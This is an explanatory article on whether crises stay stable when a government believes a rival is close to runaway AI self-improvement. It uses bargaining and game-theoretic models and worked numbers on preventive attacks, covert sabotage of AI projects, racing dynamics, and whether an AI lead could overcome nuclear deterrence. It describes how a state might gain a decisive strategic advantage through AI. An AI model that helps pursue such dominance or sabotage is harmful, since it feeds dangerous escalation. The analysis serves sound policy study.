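# Crisis stability when a rival is believed close to runaway AI self-improvement

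## What runaway AI self-improvement and crisis stability mean

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains, or believes it would gain, by striking first. Strategists developed the idea for nuclear confrontations. Some have more recently asked whether stability would hold if a government concluded that a rival's AI systems were about to take over AI research and that the resulting progress would be too fast to match.

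In the typical case, an intelligence service reports that a rival is weeks or months from runaway AI self-improvement. The report has gaps, but the head of government still has to choose a response. She can wait. She can propose a pause, which is worth little without verification, meaning checks by inspection or technical means that the other side is keeping the agreement. She can have spies try to steal the rival's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, since whoever copies them has the model. She can threaten to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states use this threat to deter one another's bids for AI dominance, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Finally, she can attack with malware or missiles.

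No such crisis has happened, so knowledge about it comes from theory, older cases such as nuclear programmes, and tabletop exercises, which are moderated discussions where players take roles and decide how to respond to a scenario. People can already measure one part of the problem, the amount of AI research that AI systems do, but only badly.

### The feedback loop

Writers on the subject often describe the rival as close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ, and most of those in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) also require some autonomy.

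The greater worry is that such a system might speed up research. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability that results from AI systems improving AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

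*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent recent statement of the idea. Its 22 authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. In their account, AI systems first become good enough at research tasks to enlarge the workforce. The larger workforce builds a better system, which takes over more of the tasks and does them faster, and the workforce grows again.

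That workforce could be equivalent to some 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million such tasks a day, each counted as one researcher's daily work. Chan and colleagues allow for the figure being ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

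More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, since ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues borrow a formula from growth economics to weigh the two effects:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β then determines how that growth rate changes as the software improves. It rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls toward zero if r is below 1.

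Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose work the paper uses, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then software improves more than ten times as fast as today, and what is now a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

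These estimates are uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals for r extend below 1, so the data are also compatible with a loop that fades. The average λ is also suspiciously high. In the growth theory that Ord describes, λ does not exceed 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The high average may result from a flaw that Chan and colleagues point out. Computing power grew alongside research staff in the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips.

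A shortage of computing power could also stop the loop directly. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. Whether experiments must grow that way is unresolved. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine the question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and data from the physical world, in biology for instance, arrive slowly no matter how many digital researchers there are.

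Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. Many models of self-improvement produce a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each round. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and a rival limited to that pace could still make alarming advances, but they would come in steps.

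The self-improvement loop matters between states because it can turn a small lead into a large one. At today's pace, a state three months behind the leader lacks three months of progress. Once the leader has worked at ten times that pace for three months, the same three-month lag amounts to thirty months of progress at the old rate. Ord expects self-improvement to make winner-take-all outcomes more likely for this reason, and Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

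A state that reaches a technology before its rivals has a first-mover advantage, which may be brief. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Whether a first-mover advantage would become decisive is disputed. Chan and colleagues think it could, but they also note that capabilities spread to followers and that laboratories and supply chains may hold back even a superhuman system.

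### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the classic account of why a crisis can end in a war that neither side wants. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he thinks that the householder thinks so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Either man may shoot without wishing to kill the other if he believes the other expects an attack and there is some benefit to firing first.

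An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the benefit of striking first. Suppose a state would lose 100 in a war its rival starts, 60 in a war it starts itself, and nothing in peace. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the state puts the chance of a rival attack below 60%. If striking first would disarm the rival almost completely, the state might lose only 20 in a war it starts. The threshold then falls to 20%, and a false alarm may be enough to push the state's estimate above it. The rival can make the same calculation. Knowing that its opponent is now more likely to attack, it raises its own estimate of the danger, which gives the opponent further reason for alarm.

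Nuclear powers avoided the worst of this by building a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. If the victim can always retaliate, starting a war is nearly as damaging as being attacked, so only near-certainty of an attack would justify going first. Schelling's condition for a stable balance was that a first strike by either side could not destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

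Arms-race stability is separate from crisis stability and concerns whether states have an incentive in peacetime to build more weapons or build them faster. Two navies competing to build missile submarines are in an arms race, but each hidden submarine makes a surprise attack less rewarding. A race in AI research could be just as intense and leave crisis stability intact if both governments were confident that their nuclear forces would survive whatever the other side's AI made possible.

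In the AI case, unlike Schelling's, a leader may expect to lose more by keeping the peace than by starting a war. In the first set of numbers, starting a war means a loss of 60. If a leader expects to lose 70 by waiting, because the rival will dominate her country afterwards, she has a reason to attack even if she is sure that the rival has no plan to. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack is made on a rival believed to be about to attack. The United States was thinking of prevention when it considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, a case that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Writers on the subject use the two terms loosely. Chan and colleagues, for example, warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals into "preemptive action", but the danger they describe is a preventive attack.

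The two motives can reinforce each other. A state that leads in AI and knows its rival is tempted to attack its data centres has reason to expect an attack, and so has its own motive to preempt it. The leading state could try to calm its rival by promising not to exploit its future strength. But it will later have both the power and the incentive to break that promise, which theorists call a commitment problem.

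In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do, even if they are wrong, and Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". The belief that a rival is close to an intelligence explosion could therefore start a war even if such an explosion is technically impossible.

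### How much AI research AI does at the end of 2026

Researchers often call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree on what the phrase covers. In a July note on their paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, write that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no humans. A claim that self-improvement "has begun" can therefore be true on one definition and false on another, which could cause confusion if the phrase appears in an intelligence report.

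Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a strict definition of AI self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that "We are not there yet". It also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure is self-reported and measures only code, which is one part of research.

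Anthropic published a broader measure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index grades research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest grade the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. These are Anthropic's own numbers too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that no standard method exists for such measurements and that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI systems evaluate AI work. Anthropic plans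 to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

OpenAI publishes less that allows comparison. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the September paper, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. This claim is also self-reported. However, its GPT-6 model fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. The company's target date for an AI researcher that can advance the field is March 2028.

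The best outside check is METR's, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. But METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training.

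This is much stronger evidence than a company's count of its own code, but outsiders cannot fully check it. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. She reports that METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and only for tasks that are easy to measure. The study also covers only one company.

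At least for Anthropic, METR's findings weaken two sceptical points that Todd made in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* this spring. He judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. He also suspected that one striking result might come from an unusual jump in training compute.

A related disagreement was over how much more productive staff must become before overall progress doubles in speed. Anthropic estimated that it would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it then observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed about fivefold. By the autumn, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, while the measured pace of progress had nearly doubled.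 These self-reports come from informal polls and interviews, but if they are roughly right, the lower guess was closer.

None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's scores have risen faster since October 2025, but in an explosion the rate of increase would have to keep growing. METR found that AI's contribution was growing, which could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain that had not yet levelled out. METR's July note lists ways an acceleration could fizzle, including shortages of data and computing power, and skills that don't carry over to other work. METR found none of these arguments overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Before the November results, Chan and colleagues wrote that productivity gains had not reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

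A government may find it hard to tell when a rival crosses that threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR had confidential data, interviews and Anthropic's cooperation, which is more than a foreign intelligence service would have, and its estimate of the speed-up still ranged from modest to threefold.

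## Why fear of a coming power shift can lead to attack

Wars kill people and destroy things that both sides would rather keep. If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, they should be able to agree on a similar outcome without fighting and share what they save. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why governments sometimes fight anyway. Scholars still use his answer to explain preventive attacks, including possible attacks on AI projects.

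### War as a failed bargain

In Fearon's model, two states want to divide something worth 1 in total, such as territory. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. State A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost A an amount a and State B an amount b. On average, A gets p − a from war, so it should accept any larger share. B gets 1 − p − b, so it should accept any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. Both states therefore do better with any division that gives A between p − a and p + b than they would by fighting. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, that range is 40% to 60%.

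Fearon gave three reasons why states might fight anyway. A government may know things about its own strength or resolve that its rival doesn't, and may bluff about them. Some prizes are hard to divide, although side payments can usually solve this. And a state may have no way to bind itself to a deal, which is the commitment problem.

Bluffing and misjudgement could well get worse with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, so two governments are likely to judge the balance of power differently. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers were already in its systems. Both could then go to war expecting to win.

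Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two states with complete information can still fight if power is about to shift quickly from one to the other. The declining state can get good terms today because its rival would probably lose a war. But the rival cannot commit to keeping those terms, because it will be able to demand better ones once it is stronger. This commitment problem can lead to war even if the rival sincerely wants peace and offers large concessions now. If the rival's coming gain in strength is big and fast enough, even handing over everything in dispute today would not make up for what the declining state expects to lose, so that state does better to fight while it is still strong.

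### A worked example

The following invented numbers illustrate the argument. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. Each values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The rival would win a war now with probability 0.3. If an intelligence report about its AI programme is right, that probability rises to 0.9 next period and stays there. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good, and each side loses 0.1 in every period from then on.

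If the declining state attacks now, it expects 0.7 of the prize minus 0.1 in costs, which comes to 0.6 per period, or 6 in total.

If the declining state waits, it has to offer the rival at least what the rival could get by fighting today, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. It keeps 0.8 for this period. If the report is right, the rival can demand 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from the next period on, which leaves the declining state 0.2 per period. Those later payoffs will be worth 2 when they start, which is 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. If the report is wrong, the declining state keeps 0.8 in every period, and waiting is worth 8.

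Let q be the probability the declining state's leader assigns to the report being true. Waiting is worth 2.6q + 8(1 − q), or 8 − 5.4q. This is less than the 6 she expects from war once q exceeds 2 / 5.4, about 37%. She can thus have reason to attack even if she thinks the report is probably wrong. If she is sure the report is true, concessions do not change her mind. Even if the rival gave up the whole prize today, waiting would be worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, less than half of what she expects from war.

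The threshold depends heavily on the costs of war. If they fall from 0.1 to 0.05 per period, it drops to about 19%. If they rise to 0.27, attack is barely worthwhile even for a leader who is certain of the shift. At 0.5, attack is never worthwhile, because war is then worth only 2 while waiting is worth at least 6.4. High costs make attack less attractive today and limit what the stronger rival can demand later, since the rival would bear those costs too. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious reason costs could be this high.

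The speed of the shift also matters, because a slow rise in power leaves time to adjust the terms. If the rival's chance of winning climbed from 0.3 to 0.9 in ten equal steps instead of one, the rival could make concessions for several periods while it was still weak, and waiting would be worth about 7.0, more than war. An intelligence explosion is dangerous in this framework because it could squeeze the whole change into one step.

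The example also assumes that a single strike settles the matter, but an attack on data centres might only delay the rival. Suppose instead that the war's costs still add up to 1 over all periods, but the attacker keeps its winnings only until the rival recovers. After that, the two bargain as if there had been no attack.

| How long the strike holds the rival back | Value of attack if the report is right | Value of attack if the report is wrong | Belief at which attack pays |
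|---|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 2.4 | 6.7 | Never |
| 5 periods | 3.0 | 6.6 | 76% |
| 10 periods | 4.3 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 20 periods | 5.4 | 6.1 | 40% |
| For good | 6.0 | 6.0 | 37% |

Waiting is still worth 2.6 or 8. If a period is a year, a strike that sets the rival back three years is not worth a war at these costs, even to a leader who fully believes the report.

Covert sabotage looks more tempting because it may not start a war. Postponing the shift by one period would give the declining state one more period at 0.8 instead of 0.2, which is worth 0.54 today. If the operation itself subtracted 0.1 in total, it would be worthwhile once the state believed the shift was more than about 19% likely. This holds only if the rival does not retaliate, and a small chance of war would cancel out so small a gain.

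Other assumptions could overstate or understate the incentive to attack. The leader learns nothing by waiting, although another month of intelligence could be worth having. She cares only about the average outcome, whereas a real leader might fear the worst case more. The stronger rival takes everything it can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines that last assumption. In its model, a state must choose between fighting a preventive war, which loses it c, and waiting, which loses it V if the rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it. The state attacks when it thinks the probability of losing V is above c / V. The worked example has the same form, since attacking loses 2 compared with an undisturbed peace and a real shift loses 5.4, so the ratio is again 37%.

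The attack makes sense only if AI can give someone a decisive advantage, the rival is on course to get it, and the rival would use it to threaten the government's survival. Patell and Guest point out that a government might doubt any of these. A leader who is 70% sure of each, given the ones before it, puts the combined probability at 34%, just under the threshold in the example. At 75% each, she puts it at 42% and attacks, so a few points of extra confidence on each question are enough to change the decision. Evidence about the rival's research progress bears directly on only the second question. Credible promises of restraint would affect her confidence in the third, which concerns the rival's intentions.

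### When the rival can hide what it is doing

In Powell's account, the shift in power happens without either state choosing it, as with economic growth. An AI programme is partly a choice, and a rival that expects to be attacked for starting one could decide not to. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model this choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). One state decides whether to invest in a military capability that will strengthen it after a delay. Its adversary receives an imperfect signal about the decision and then either attacks or bargains.

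If the adversary could see the investment perfectly, there would be no war. The adversary would let the investment happen if the expected shift in power were small compared with the losses from fighting. If the shift were large enough to justify an attack, the threat of one would deter the other state from investing.

This arrangement fails when a state can arm in secret. If its adversary attacked only on firm proof, the state would be tempted to arm secretly and reveal its weapons only once it had them. If the adversary always attacked, the state would gain nothing by arming, so it wouldn't arm and the attacks would be pointless. Neither policy can last, so both sides act unpredictably. The state sometimes arms, and the adversary sometimes attacks without having found any evidence of arming.

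Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that her rival has a secret project, and her spies would find a real one half the time. They find nothing. Before the search, there was a 30% chance that a project existed and they would miss it, and a 40% chance that there was none, so her estimate falls to 30 / 70, or 43%. That is still above the 37% threshold, so she attacks, even though she thinks there is a 57% chance that no project exists.

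Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it on a target that isn't arming. When an attack would be effective and war costs are low, a state needs less suspicion to justify it. At the 19% threshold that goes with the lower war costs, about four attacks in five would hit a rival that isn't arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

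Their encouraging result about transparency may apply only partly to AI. In the model, visible arming leads to peace because the rival can avoid an attack by giving up the investment. A weapons programme has few other uses, but a country that stopped advanced AI research would also lose medical, scientific and commercial benefits, and its companies would object. If the rival will not stop on terms its adversary could accept, better intelligence removes the risk of attacking an innocent target but does not solve Powell's problem, because the adversary can see the shift coming and has as much reason as before to act.

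### Why some analysts expect no attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this theory to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. RAND, the American research organisation, released a retitled version with the same conclusion, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark quotes the RAND version at length in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

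Their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift a leader expects, how well an attack would work, how much she would lose by attacking, and whether she thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. In the worked example, the power shift is the jump from 0.3 to 0.9, along with its speed and how long it lasts. The effectiveness of an attack is the length of the delay, and the loss from attacking is 0.1 per period. Inevitability is the assumption that a stronger rival will press its advantage.

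According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger of attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. To gamble on war, a leader would also have to believe that force could stop the rival and that the attack would not escalate into a general war with equally bad results. Few situations meet all these conditions, which is the main reason to think war unlikely. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack.

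An earlier RAND study, *Striking First* (2006), covers both preventive and preemptive attacks. It treats the choice as depending on how certain the threat is and how much a state gains by striking first rather than letting the enemy attack on its own terms. Political consequences can also deter an attack. In October 1973, Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt because the political harm outweighed a considerable military advantage. A preventive attack is even harder to defend abroad, since international law usually does not accept it as self-defence. A government that bombed a rival's data centres because of a forecast about AI research would struggle to persuade other countries that the danger was real.

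Burdette and Demelash also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the leader may be more dangerous than the state that is falling behind. Under the bargaining model, this may be because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that fears a rival's AGI has to act on a prediction. The leader may also expect its new capabilities to make an attack easier and more effective, which would make it more willing to attack. If so, a government that learns of a rival's breakthrough has to worry about being attacked while it tries to catch up, even if it has no plan to attack.

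Analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest put Burdette and his co-authors at one extreme, which holds that it is very unlikely, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the other. Much of the disagreement is about what leaders believe. Leaders who see AI as an ordinary technology have little reason to start a preventive war, while those who expect it to give one side a decisive and permanent advantage have much more. Clark points out that government advisers who convince a leader that AGI will transform the world may make her more careful about its dangers, but they also give her one of the beliefs that make an attack look sensible.

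Public statements give only weak evidence of those beliefs. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which fits the more dangerous view. They also write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. Neither shows how either government would respond to a report that its rival was weeks from an intelligence explosion. The judgement that war is unlikely dates from 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic that METR measured, and it rests on reasoning about scenarios rather than a measured probability. Still, that reasoning does not depend on AI progress being slow, because even a leader who fully expects an intelligence explosion would have to believe that an attack would work and that its consequences would be bearable.

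### Racing instead of attacking

A leader who decides against war can still speed up her own country's AI programme. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, studies when two countries will do this. It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either to develop AGI at a baseline speed or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risks.

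The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for uncontrolled AI, misuse of AI to build weapons, or conflict between the great powers.

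Accelerating while the other country holds back thus raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but subtracts c from its payoff. If the gain is larger than c, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each country does better by accelerating, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. If c is larger, accelerating is no longer the better choice in every case.

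For example, if A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3 (again invented numbers), accelerating alone adds 1.2 to a country's expected prize. The table gives one country's overall payoff.

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| It accelerates, the rival holds back | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Both accelerate | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| It holds back, the rival accelerates | 4.8 | 3.8 |

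With c = 1, acceleration is better in both cases, 7.2 against 7.0 and 6.0 against 4.8. With c = 2, a country does better by matching its rival. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, in which both countries hold back or both accelerate. In this case, a country will hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is above 60%. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries would need ways to verify each other's conduct before fear of a catastrophe could restrain them.

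In a longer version of the game, countries choose a speed in each round, AGI may or may not arrive, and they earn interim returns until it does. Let p be the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round, C the interim return when both hold back, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one speed, holding back together is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

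When AGI is far off, p is close to 1, the fraction on the left is small, and the interim returns determine the outcome. As AGI gets closer, p falls and the fraction grows, which magnifies whichever is greater, the gain from accelerating or the shared danger. If c = 1, mutual restraint requires C to exceed F by about 0.02 when p = 0.9 and by 0.8 when p = 0.2. But if c = 2, the left side is negative, and a lower p makes restraint easier to sustain. So the approach of AGI could make a race harder or easier to stop, depending on how the two governments weigh danger against advantage.

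These results rest on strong simplifications, most of which Abraham and colleagues list. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, and that the two countries are alike, choose at the same time, and agree on the size of the risks and rewards. It also assumes that speed always raises risk and that coming second has no hidden benefits, such as the chance to copy the leader cheaply. None of the payoffs comes from data. Neither country can attack the other in the model, so it explains why countries might rush but not why one might start a war. The two are still connected, because a country that accelerates brings forward the shift in power its rival fears.

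*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result with a model in which the winner takes almost everything. The size of the catastrophic risk has no effect on whether a player deploys its AI or delays. A higher risk only widens the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it on average. The table shows a similar effect when the rival accelerates. Both of a country's options then include the cost c, so c cancels out and accelerating is better by 1.2 however large the danger is. The more hopeful RAND finding, that a large enough c makes restraint possible, depends on the other case, in which the rival can be trusted to hold back and one's own restraint prevents the catastrophe.

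Unlike the speed model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lets its players, the United States and China, sabotage each other. In the simplest game, played once, mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but each side prefers sabotage, so both do it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might make possible), repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition more intense and the situation less stable.

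Repeated play often helps rivals cooperate, because each fears that the other will punish cheating in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues explain that this works when the game has no known end and players care enough about the future. The threat of punishment is much weaker in a race that one breakthrough could end, since a country that expects to win soon has little reason to fear what happens in later rounds.

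Root's starting point also depends on sabotage being worthwhile whatever the other side does. That is plausible if sabotage takes few resources and is hard to trace, as in the worked example, where covertly delaying the rival became worthwhile at a much lower level of belief than war did. It is less plausible if the victim can identify the attacker and respond with force. Preemptive strikes make matters worse only to the extent that striking first brings an advantage, which a secure second-strike capability is meant to remove.

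In his last game, Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation to stop AGI spreading, but only if both governments take them seriously. Using the numbers in the table, suppose one government puts the shared cost at 2 and its rival puts it at 1. The rival accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried government's best reply is to accelerate too.

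## Whether reaching advanced AI first would be decisive

The bargaining example assumed that an AI programme could raise a country's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.9. Analysts disagree about whether AI could do this against a country with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, who writes about nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that as long as deterrence holds, even a state with much better AI has to limit its demands on nuclear-armed rivals for fear of retaliation. If AI undermines deterrence, he said, that state could threaten and dominate all of them.

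### The case for a decisive lead

In his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND described two ways AGI could shift power. One is the sudden appearance of "wonder weapons" that give the first country to build them a decisive advantage. The other is a broader change in the balance of power, for instance through economic growth. Mitre asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people in the field. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

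Nobody can say exactly what a wonder weapon would be. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists the usual candidates, including a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy and sensors that locate its nuclear weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest cases for a decisive advantage in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 troops and 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or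 three years in AI would give as much advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also expects the economy to grow by tens of percent a year. At 30%, it would grow almost fourteenfold in a decade. He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion were fast, because superhuman hacking might shut down an enemy's forces before anyone had built the new weapons.

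Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" has overwhelming power in non-nuclear conflict, but its rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can also neutralise those weapons, for example by making the oceans transparent to its sensors or building very good missile defences.

*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives a hypothetical example, not a forecast, of the danger to submarines. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. Before the last planned American Columbia-class submarine first deployed, the science of detecting it would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of its service life.

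### Why nuclear weapons might still deter

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains how rational states can end up at war, doubts that AI could produce a strategic monopoly. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he uses "AGI" for anything from today's models to superintelligence, but he rules out systems that could break the laws of physics, predict a general's private coin toss, or forecast the outcome of very complex events. He points out that if one allows AI any imaginable power, no defence is possible and there is little left to discuss.

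A state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying its rival's weapons before they are fired or by stopping nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned the first time, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real enemy, and simulations depend on assumptions that nobody can check. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds of success.

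Destroying all of a rival's launchers is hard even when each strike is very likely to succeed. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. If the true figure for each launcher is 90%, about ten will survive. The attacker's leader would have to decide whether to strike without knowing which figure was right.

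The defender can also make the task harder by deploying decoys and moving its launchers at random. If the oceans became transparent, it could put submarines in a large lake in its own territory, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai. It could protect its command systems against hacking by keeping them off outside networks and using randomised code tables on paper. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. Fearon also cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer, especially if the defender uses enough deception.

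Missile defence has similar weaknesses. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling small devices into the enemy's cities or sending them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

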